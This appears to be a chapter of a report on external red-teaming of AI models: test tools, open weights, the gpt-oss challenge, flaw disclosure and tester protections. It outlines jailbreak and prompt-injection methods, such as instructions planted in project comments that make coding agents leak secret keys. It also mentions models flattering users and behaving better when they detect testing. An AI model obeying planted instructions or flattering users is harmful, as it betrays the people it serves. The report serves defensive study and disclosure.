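A company that mainly needs local and professional knowledge can recruit people who have it without opening its tests to everyone. In July 2026, Siva Kumar (2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part of the programme is a network of specialists in particular languages, regions, technical subjects and types of attack, who will work with Microsoft's own red team. The other part is gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents.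 A research group at New York University received $25,000 (NYU, 2026).

The laboratories can spend Microsoft's gift as they like, and the company says it doesn't want to steer their research towards its products. They therefore have more freedom than contractors usually do, but they also needn't test anything Microsoft sells. A laboratory that hopes for another gift may be reluctant to embarrass the company. The announcement doesn't list any flaws found so far.

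An invited network should produce fewer invalid reports than a public exercise, and its members can help judge answers as well as collect them. But Microsoft has to know what knowledge it lacks before it can recruit someone who has it. The company could reduce that problem by keeping a public reporting channel open and using unexpected reports to decide whom to invite next.

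## What do open-source test tools and open model weights add?

Open-source tools let a specialist who finds a flaw in one model share a test for it that anyone can run on other models. Open weights let testers look inside a model or retrain it, as well as prompt it. But attackers can do the same, and the developer can't withdraw the model once its weights are public.

### How a test tool works

A test tool needs a set of test inputs, a connection to the target model, a judge that decides whether each answer is a failure, and a log. In NVIDIA's garak, the inputs come from *probes*, small programs that each look for one kind of weakness, such as leaking private data. A *detector* then checks the answers for that weakness. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 probes. The target can be a model on the user's own computer, a commercial model or a complete application.

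By default, garak sends each prompt five times, which is enough to catch common failures but not rare ones. A good result also doesn't always mean a model is safer. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT failed many more tests with encoded prompts than an older, weaker model did, probably because the older model couldn't decode them.

Inspect is a more general framework from AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI. Users combine a dataset, a scoring method and, for agents, simulated tools, then read the logs in a viewer. UK AISI's *Inspect* advertises over 200 ready-made tests, which cover safety and skills such as coding and mathematics. At DEF CON in 2024, participants could use Inspect to file their reports on OLMo, and CSET's prizewinner thought Inspect's automatic testing gave people a big advantage.

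Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has an AI model write the inputs. The user picks a *seed*, a short description of a situation, such as a person in a manic episode whose ideas the model being tested might flatter. An "auditor" model plays that person for up to 30 turns and can go back and try a different approach if the tested model resists. A third model scores the conversation, citing messages as evidence. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full run usually takes a few hours and costs a significant amount.

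| Project | What a contributor writes | Current size | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A probe and, if needed, a detector | Over 190 probes | NVIDIA |
| Inspect Evals, the library of tests for Inspect | A dataset, a task and a scoring method | Over 120 evaluations, with more than 200 tasks | Generality Labs, a London nonprofit |
| Petri | A seed or a scoring guide | Over 170 seeds and 38 scoring scales | Meridian Labs |

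Anthropic originally maintained Petri but has handed it to Meridian Labs, saying this would help people see the results as neutral. The handover was a sensible precaution because Petri also tests models from Anthropic's competitors.

Far more people use these tools than write tests for them. In February 2026, AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, counted 71 contributors to garak, while almost 7,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

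### How people add tests and check them

To add a probe to garak, a contributor adapts an existing one and tries it on a dummy model that returns nothing. This shows whether the code runs before anyone pays to use a real model. The contributor then submits the code to the maintainers.

Inspect Evals used to have much stricter checks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week volunteer groups, each with five to ten engineers and a manager. Volunteers wrote a plan for review, then worked in pairs to check each other's code. They also ran the test on a leading model to see whether its score was within 5% of the published result. Scores often fell outside that range because the original researchers hadn't published all their settings.

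Volunteers who couldn't afford to run the whole test used a random sample of its questions, which made this check unreliable. Suppose the 5% means percentage points, and a volunteer samples 100 questions from a test where the model gets half the answers right. A correct copy of the test would then fail the check about a quarter of the time.

As the library grew, the maintainers found that they couldn't review everything this thoroughly. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* announced that they would stop accepting code for new tests on May 8, 2026. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to a fixed version. Automated checks confirm that this version exists and that the name isn't already taken. An AI reviewer then checks that the code matches its description and contains nothing dangerous, such as a way to steal passwords. Contributors can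 appeal, and the maintainers can overrule the AI reviewer.

Tests no longer have to meet the old quality standards, although the maintainers plan to show users how well each test meets them. By November, the maintainers were accepting changes to the library's code only from people they had approved in advance. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) asks everyone else to report problems and upload logs that demonstrate them. Sharing a new test is therefore easier than before, but correcting an old one is harder, and users have to do more of the quality control themselves.

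### How shared tests go wrong

A mistake in a shared test affects everyone who uses it, and mistakes in the judge are especially serious. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes attacks on four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, considered only 1,437 of them harmful, although the paper seems to print the percentages the wrong way round. The researchers then gave four other automatic judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

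The paper's title makes the judges look a little worse than they are, because the sample left out the easy cases. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, which a judge can usually recognise. But people calculate attack success rates from the answers that judges flag, so errors among those answers matter most.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms a bigger problem. One attack in the study could try a request up to 10,000 times with small changes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would report about ten successes against a model that had never failed. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges does not reliably solve this, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

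The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request and adjusting success rates for false alarms. They also selected the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. A test limited to those requests would be more reliable, but it could miss subtle kinds of harm.

Published tests can also leak into the text that developers collect to train their next model. The model may then learn the answers, or learn to refuse those prompts, without becoming more capable or safer. The usual remedy is to keep some questions private. However, Abbas and colleagues found that each research group had its own access rules, which made it difficult to run private tests through a shared library. They would like a trusted central body to hold the private tests. Outsiders also can't correct mistakes in questions they can't see. Test writers could reduce this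 problem by publishing the code and some examples, then asking an independent reviewer to check the rest.

A test becomes less useful as developers train models to resist the attacks it contains, even if the test never leaks. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, whether plain or using standard jailbreaks. A new attack that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time. They concluded that the models had memorised what known attacks look like. Similarly, the attack prompts that Feffer and colleagues generated for their study of instructions failed until a program refined them using the target's replies.

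Test writers therefore have to keep adding new attacks or use tools that adapt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 20-hour run against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in which older methods stopped finding new flaws early. A method that kept varying its prompts was still finding them later.

Petri started with 111 seed scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more three months later. It also included changes meant to make the tests more realistic, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. A later add-on runs the tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

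Adding new material to a test makes it more difficult to compare models over time, since a lower score may only mean the test has become harder. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to change a test's version number whenever an edit could affect its results. Testers who want to measure progress can run the old version alongside the new one.

### What testers can do with a model's weights

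Testers who have a model's weights can test exactly the same model again years later. The researchers who studied judges left out commercial models partly because companies change or withdraw them without notice. They had also found that submitting harmful material often got accounts suspended. A local copy avoids both problems. It also keeps test questions private, whereas testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

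The weights also let researchers see what happens inside the model. Ye and colleagues used them to study why prompt injection works. Chat software labels each piece of text by its source, such as the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning. The model should follow the user's instructions but treat a web page only as information. The researchers put the same neutral passages behind each label and recorded the numbers the model computed as it processed them. They trained a simple classifier to identify the label from those numbers. Because the passages were the same for every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

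They then tried the classifier on a real conversation, where it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with the labels removed and 85% with everything labelled as the user's words. The model was identifying its own reasoning by its style rather than its label. A similar confusion predicted which attacks on agents would work. In 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command looked least like the user's words to the model, and 70% of the time when it looked most like them.

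Nobody could have made these measurements through a chat window. They may explain why a language model doesn't separate instructions from data, the problem David C described. A developer could also use them to check whether a fix helps the model recognise where text comes from or only teaches it to spot one more attack.

But the attack didn't require the weights, and it also worked on OpenAI's closed models, with success rates of 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 family. The weights were more useful for explaining the flaw than for finding it. GPT-5 probably fails for the same reason as the open models, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they took internal measurements on only four open models.

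Testers can also retrain an open model to see how dangerous it could become, which is a much stricter test than asking it for dangerous information and counting the refusals. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that even after extra training in biology and hacking, the retrained model was weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and only slightly better than other open models at biology.

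### What the developer gives up

When ChatGPT began to flatter its users, OpenAI could restore the previous version for everyone, but it can't do that with gpt-oss because the model's weights are public. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices* that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer enforce safeguards or revoke anyone's access. The developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the old one for harmful purposes will keep it. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing, or run it without any filters.

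OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from gpt-oss-120b's training data. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because a user would have to supply the missing knowledge. OpenAI's main argument for releasing the model was that it added little to what was already available. OpenAI had deliberately made a more dangerous version of the model, and it reported that at least one existing open model came close to that version on most of its biology tests.

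That argument is reasonable for a single release, but each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models could become very dangerous without any one release seeming to matter.

### The gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI opened a public contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, the day it released the model. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and offered ten prizes of $50,000. It could help developers improve later models, but it came too late to affect the decision to release this one.

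Teams had three weeks to submit up to five flaws that nobody had reported before. A copy of the rules, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), lists topics such as deception, sabotage, leaking data and behaving differently during tests. For each flaw, teams had to provide the prompts, the model's answers and a way to reproduce the result. They also had to explain how they found the flaws and who might exploit them.

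The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and AISI, among others. They scored each flaw from 0 to 10 for severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and insight into testing methods. A top score for reproducibility required a program that demonstrated the flaw automatically in several variations. This was a far higher standard than in Gray Swan's contests, where an attack had to work only once.

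The rules allowed teams to inspect the weights but not to change them. The contest therefore didn't cover the risk that someone will retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which is the risk that most clearly separates open models from closed ones. OpenAI had already studied this itself, and a contest to make a model more dangerous would have been hard to run responsibly. Still, because of this gap, the results provide little evidence about whether releasing the weights was safe.

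OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a Munich research centre. About one entry in 60 won a prize.

One winning team, from University College London and the company Holistic AI, showed that a model can seem safe by itself but fail as part of an agent. In one test, an attacker inserted an instruction as the main agent passed a task to a second agent. The attack worked 67% of the time but never when the team tested the model by itself. These figures come from a press release by Holistic AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, but they support Sinha and colleagues' advice to test whole systems.

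Ye and Cui entered an early version of their work on imitated reasoning in the safety evaluation competition on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Nils Durner, another participant, described the closing workshop in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. He called their entry his favourite project and praised the team for including code that others could run. Another entry, from Northeastern University, became the public report *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which describes five ways the model can fail.

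Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, attacked the model for about 15 hours and judged it exceptionally robust to jailbreaks that don't use the weights. But an attack of this kind by Ye and colleagues succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence for having several teams with different ideas test a model, though the Chicago team might have found the same weakness with more time.

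Weedon welcomed the contest but criticised OpenAI for rewarding only new kinds of flaw, which drew attention away from known harms such as misinformation, sexual images of children and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. OpenAI also hadn't published a list of known flaws, so participants couldn't be sure what would count as new.

The scoring favoured new flaws less strongly than the task description did. If the judges gave each of the five scores equal weight, a known flaw could earn 40 points out of 50. But participants had only three weeks, and few would have spent them on a flaw the organisers had said they didn't want. OpenAI could have offered some of the prizes for better ways to measure or reduce known harms.

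Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would decide which findings to act on. The article appeared two days after the contest opened, too early to cover the outcome. Neither Durner nor Holistic AI mentions any changes OpenAI made in response. But the contest produced methods and code that other testers can use. Most contests leave less behind, although Gray Swan also released its simulated environments.

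### Which lessons from open-source software apply?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) thinks AI developers should learn from the history of open-source software. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, it says companies that use open-source software should also help maintain it. CISA cites an estimate that the world's open-source software cost $4.15 billion to produce but is worth $8.8 trillion, so its users gain far more than they contribute.

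Open-source test tools can be short of maintainers, as OpenSSL was before Heartbleed, when it had a single full-time developer. Inspect Evals has already had to reduce its checks because its maintainers couldn't keep up. AISI funded the early development of Inspect Evals, and the charity Open Philanthropy paid to coordinate its volunteers. AI companies that use such tests could pay for reviewers or provide staff to correct mistakes.

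CISA also wants the websites that distribute models to follow the security rules developed for software repositories. This is just as relevant, because people download both from strangers. Inspect Evals already points to a fixed version of each test, which prevents a contributor from quietly replacing it with something malicious.

CISA says most security experts think that publishing tools that both defenders and attackers can use does more good than harm, partly because attackers would often get them anyway. This is a strong argument for publishing garak, since a determined attacker could write similar prompts. It is weaker for a powerful model that costs a great deal to train, because most attackers couldn't make their own, though they might be able to get a similar model if another developer has released one.

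Publishing weights also reveals less than publishing source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. CISA notes that users without the training data have limited ability to understand or correct a model's flaws. Ye and colleagues learned a lot from weights alone, but they had to invent a way to measure one particular thing. Someone looking for a hidden behaviour would often need to know what to measure.

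CISA distinguishes harms that the person running a model wants to cause from harms that they want to prevent. When testers find a flaw in an open model, a hospital that runs it will generally want to install a safer version, but a criminal who uses it to write malicious software won't. Open testing can greatly reduce the harms the hospital wants to prevent but does little to stop the criminal, so CISA also recommends measures outside the model, such as making ordinary software harder to attack.

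### The argument over secrecy

Security experts have argued since the 19th century about whether hiding how a system works is a good way to protect it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should remain safe if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system.

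In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this history to AI. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because attackers can still find a hidden flaw. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping and other designers from learning from the mistake.

These are good reasons to publish how AI safeguards work, particularly those against prompt injection. A defence that works only until attackers learn about it won't protect a user's inbox for long. A model that has memorised old attacks has much the same weakness, since it is safe only until someone thinks of a new one. Developers should therefore test their defences against people who know how those defences work.

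The argument for publishing a model's weights is much weaker. Kerckhoffs could give up secrecy about a cipher's design because its users still had a secret key, which they could change if it leaked. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it doesn't need a key, because they control the whole system and can remove its safeguards. The developer may also want to keep the model's dangerous abilities from them, not just the design of its safeguards, much as Kerckhoffs still wanted armies to keep their messages secret when a cipher's design was public.

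Secrecy is easier to justify for test questions than for the rest of a test. Like a cryptographic key, a private set of questions is small, and testers can replace it if it leaks. The code that runs the test, the scoring rules and the judge's error rate don't need the same protection, and publishing them lets outsiders check whether a good score is meaningful.

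## How does a flaw get from the finder to the people who can fix it?

When testers find a flaw, they need to report it to someone who can act on it. In software, researchers and companies argued for years about how to do this before settling on a routine called coordinated disclosure. AI developers have adopted parts of this routine, mostly for flaws that resemble ordinary security vulnerabilities.

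### The routine in software

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's developer, so that attackers can't read about it while every copy is still vulnerable. The developer's staff try to reproduce the flaw, which catches mistaken reports, and tell the finder whether they agree. Their reply reassures finders who might otherwise assume that nobody has read their report and publish it in frustration.

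A confirmed flaw usually gets a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that the nonprofit MITRE manages the list and settles disputes. Many other organisations can also issue numbers for products in their own area. The number makes it clear which flaw people mean and lets a business scan its machines for it.

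The developer then writes a patch and tests it, because a hurried patch can break something else or leave part of the flaw unfixed. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a date to publish the flaw, often 90 days after the report. Without a deadline, a developer could put off the repair indefinitely. Once the flaw is published, users learn why they should install the patch, the finder gets credit, and other developers can check their own products.

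If several companies' products share a flaw, the companies need to hear about it at roughly the same time, because attackers can learn from the first patch what to look for in the other products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988. The finder reports the flaw once to CERT/CC, and its staff contact the companies.

### Two AI flaws, step by step

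CERT/CC has tried to handle jailbreaks in the same way. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note on a jailbreak that affected a single model. Within weeks, a finder reported a harder case: a jailbreak that worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It wrapped a forbidden request in layers of fiction.

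CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that CERT/CC began contacting companies on March 6 and published on April 25, 50 days later. By then, six of the seven companies on its list had given no statement. The list leaves out Microsoft, although Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services.

The seventh company, DeepSeek, replied after three weeks. It didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, but said that the model had invented the confidential settings it seemed to reveal. DeepSeek therefore considered this "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC's list marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" as a result, although the same note names DeepSeek's service among those the jailbreak worked on.

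Readers of the note can't tell whether the companies fixed anything. In the solutions section, CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with the six missing statements, though a company may have changed its service without announcing it.

In the second case, the security researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that one kind of prompt injection could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). The agents read comments and titles that strangers had written on a software project, and instructions planted there could make the agents reveal secret keys.

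All three companies paid Guan. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. None of the companies published an advisory or issued a CVE number, so people using older versions had no easy way to learn they were exposed.

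| Step | Jailbreak of eight services | Injection into three coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | CERT/CC contacted seven companies, one of them only 17 days before publication | Each company received a report |
| Confirmation | **Stalled:** one company replied, and it disputed the classification | All three companies paid, GitHub after first dismissing the report |
| Identifier | **Stalled:** a CERT/CC note number but no CVE number | **Stalled:** none |
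| Repair | Unclear | Anthropic also changed its documentation; users of older versions got no warning |
| Deadline | CERT/CC published after 50 days | Guan published about six months after first reporting to Anthropic |
| Publication | By CERT/CC, mostly without the companies' help | By the finder, not the companies |

In both cases, the main problem was how the companies responded, not getting the reports to them. In the first, most companies didn't respond publicly, and in the second, they responded to the finder but not to their users. Other finders have trouble reporting a flaw at all. Of the 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 103 either rejected reports about AI or had no channel for reports. Another 115 had a channel but didn't mention AI in their policies.

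The missing CVE numbers have a more technical cause. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, thought that giving CVE numbers to machine learning flaws would help connect academics, who already knew about many of these flaws, with the people who run the affected systems and often did not. But a CVE number works best when users can check which version they have. Cattell and colleagues point out that people who use a model over the internet usually can't see its version, and that nobody can reproduce the flaw once the developer has changed the model. This justifies the missing numbers better for the chatbots than for the coding agents, because some users had kept their agents on a particular version and could have checked it.

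### One report for many recipients

A finder who doesn't go through CERT/CC has to contact every affected company. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send each one a separate report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Careful finders will often have to do this, since many attacks that work on one model also work on others.

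Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The shortest reporting form, for security flaws at OpenAI, had 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine offered a way to make a report public, and eight had procedures for sharing reports with other organisations.

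The experts disagreed about how long a form should be. Finders wanted to answer as few questions as possible, while the people who received reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it was. Recipients also said they needed to know whether a finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Only CERT/CC and Google asked about this, so even a long form could leave it out.

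FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the system rejects the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the finder means well.

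After answering the system's questions, the finder can download the report without sending it to anyone. If they want to send it, the system uses their answers to suggest developers, government agencies and databases, and they choose among them. By default the system doesn't store reports, which matters because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for attackers.

FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, although the paper describes a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. One working route leads to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its staff will review these reports, contact the affected companies if necessary and issue CVE numbers.

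There is little evidence yet that anyone has used the form to get a flaw fixed. Before the launch, security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already discovered. They found confusing terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the developers corrected. These trials don't show what happens after someone submits the form. Neither the launch announcement nor Carnegie Mellon's article gives the number of reports or repairs.

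FLARE-AI should save finders time if enough organisations connect to it. It would have helped less with the jailbreak that affected eight services, because CERT/CC had already contacted most of the companies and couldn't make them answer.

### Who settles a disagreement?

Cattell and colleagues had proposed a remedy for disagreements two years earlier. They argue that the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a report is valid, especially when nobody else can check. In their scheme, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the developer first publishes a detailed model card that lists the problems the developer doesn't expect to solve within a year. As in the OLMo exercise, a flaw is unexpected behaviour outside what the card describes.

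The finder submits some inputs and the outputs that the model shouldn't have produced. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether they contradict the model card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel matters most when the dispute is about statistics. Suppose a company promises that its hiring model treats men and women equally, and a finder submits 50 cases where it preferred a worse-qualified man. The company may reject the report, saying that the finder picked those cases out of thousands and that the model was fair in the rest. The company's records could prove this, but they contain applicants' private data. The panel could examine them without showing them to the finder, then uphold or overturn the rejection.

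If many people use a model for something its card doesn't mention, the panel could still treat that use as covered, recommend a change to the card, or decide that the public should know about the problem. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid criticism by listing very few uses. But Cattell and colleagues don't set a threshold for "common use", and perhaps only the developer knows how many people use the model for each purpose.

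They expected the panel to have little work, because finders and companies settle most software disputes between themselves. That seems optimistic for AI. When Cattell and colleagues helped test the approach on OLMo at DEF CON in 2024, the judges sent back most of the 200 reports at the first stage. Somebody would also have to choose and pay the panel's members, and the proposal gives the panel no way to make a company fix anything. A panel could have ruled on DeepSeek's claim that the jailbreak wasn't a vulnerability, but it could have done little about the six companies that gave no statement.

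The two proposals deal with different problems, since FLARE-AI delivers reports without judging them and the panel judges them after they arrive. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had called for a central body to pass standardised reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, would combine delivery and judgement in one organisation, which would grade each jailbreak, tell all affected developers at once, set a deadline and publish how long each developer took to respond. The developers would pay for the rewards, so the organisation would need rules to keep them from influencing the grades.

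In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now part of SpaceX, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could be used against them in court. This is speculation, and a small, overworked team would also leave reports unanswered. But *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, had also warned that some organisations might prefer not to learn about flaws in their AI systems.

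Developers can also warn each other directly. Microsoft's security researchers, for instance, found that one of Anthropic's coding tools could expose secrets when it processed text from strangers. Several large developers have agreed to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much they use it.

### What a repair can mean

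A developer who accepts a report about an AI model can fix the flaw in several ways. The quickest is usually to add a filter that blocks similar requests or answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples, and they dispute Google's view that such problems need long-term work. Both sides may be right, since a developer can quickly block a known jailbreak without removing whatever made it work.

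Filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says it chose a wider "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026 with filters against hacking, than for earlier models. The filters stop some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones, and Anthropic accepts that this blocks legitimate security work. A developer that reports how many attacks a new filter stops should therefore also report how many legitimate requests it blocks.

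Retraining changes the model itself and may work on reworded prompts that a filter would miss, but it can alter other behaviour too. OpenAI learned this when several apparent improvements to GPT-4o combined to make it flatter users.

A third option is to change the product around the model. An agent that reads strangers' comments doesn't need access to every secret key in a project. If the developer removes that access, an attacker who plants an instruction in a comment may still fool the agent but can steal much less. This is often the most dependable fix for prompt injection, because it doesn't require the model to recognise every attack.

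Finally, the developer may leave the system unchanged and warn users or list the problem as a known limitation. That can be reasonable when a flaw is minor or no good repair exists. But it shouldn't count as a fix, and under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure it could stop people from reporting the flaw again.

Whichever repair the developer chooses, one failed attack isn't enough to check it. Suppose a jailbreak worked 2% of the time. Even if the developer had changed nothing, ten new independent attempts would all fail 82% of the time, and it would take about 150 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. The tester should also try rewordings that the developer didn't use to make the repair, since a filter may have learned only the examples in the report. Harmless requests on the same subject will show whether the repair blocks too much.

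Cattell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the examples from every accepted report and rerun them regularly, because a flaw that disappears from one version can come back in the next. A finder can seldom do this alone, because without access to the old version they can't compare the two, and a few refusals from the new version may be due to chance.

### When publication helps attackers

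In software, the usual view is that publishing a flaw after it has been repaired helps defenders more than attackers. Deciding whether to publish is harder when no complete repair exists. At the workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, one participant thought society might be better off with more secrecy in such cases, while another thought people should know about weaknesses in the systems they use.

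The answer depends largely on who can act on the information. An early warning would have helped users of the three coding agents, who could have removed their secret keys or turned the agents off while they waited for a fix. But users can't protect themselves from someone else's use of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and publishing the prompt before the developer blocks it mainly helps people who want to misuse it.

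A draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which Anthropic published in 2026, shows how publication can itself make a flaw more serious. It rates a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets attackers do that they couldn't do with existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

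A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score on the last measure. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets zero. Anthropic adds up the scores to give a level from 0 to 4, which its staff may raise but not lower.

The first measure changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw had just come to light and, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero overall because every scanner can find Log4Shell. Some jailbreaks therefore become safer to publish as other tools gain the same abilities, even if nobody fixes them.

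The scale covers only hacking, and Anthropic still chooses the scores for its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the initial scores are too low. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026), so other companies may at least notice scores that look wrong.

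Governments also have a reason to want a common scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its release because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of hacking tasks. The restrictions had ended by early July 2026. A jailbreak report may now affect whether anyone can use the model at all, so it matters more that someone other than the finder and the developer can judge how serious the jailbreak is.

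Finders and developers can publish some details of a flaw and withhold others. CERT/CC explained in general terms how one jailbreak worked against eight services and who was affected, which was enough to alert other developers without giving anyone a prompt to copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting finders outline their work after a repair or a fixed waiting period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. If secrecy has no end date, some finders will refuse the terms and post their jailbreaks online.

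### What can happen to the tester

People who test AI systems also risk being sued or losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith: not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Under the proposal, companies could let universities or other independent bodies approve testers, so that a company couldn't simply exclude its critics. Testers could also appeal against a ban.

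They wanted both because most AI companies' terms forbid people to generate harmful material, which anyone testing a safeguard has to attempt. A ban is the more likely penalty, as the researchers who compared automatic judges of harmful answers discovered, and a company can impose one without going to court.

US law is less threatening to testers than it once seemed, but it doesn't protect all testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to see information don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account is therefore probably not breaking this law, but someone who uses a prompt injection to read a stranger's email may well be, which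 is a good reason to test on one's own accounts.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department can change that policy, and companies can still sue. The policy covers testing for security flaws, so someone who makes a chatbot produce racist answers to study its bias can't be sure that it protects them.

Copyright law has a similar gap. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The government reviews exceptions every three years and has allowed one for security research since the 2015 review. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover tests of AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Library of Congress refused it on the advice of the Copyright Office, which thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies'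 control over accounts, not from the law on digital locks. If that is right, a new exception would have done little to help a tester whose account had been closed, and a technical safe harbour would do more. The next decision is due in 2027.

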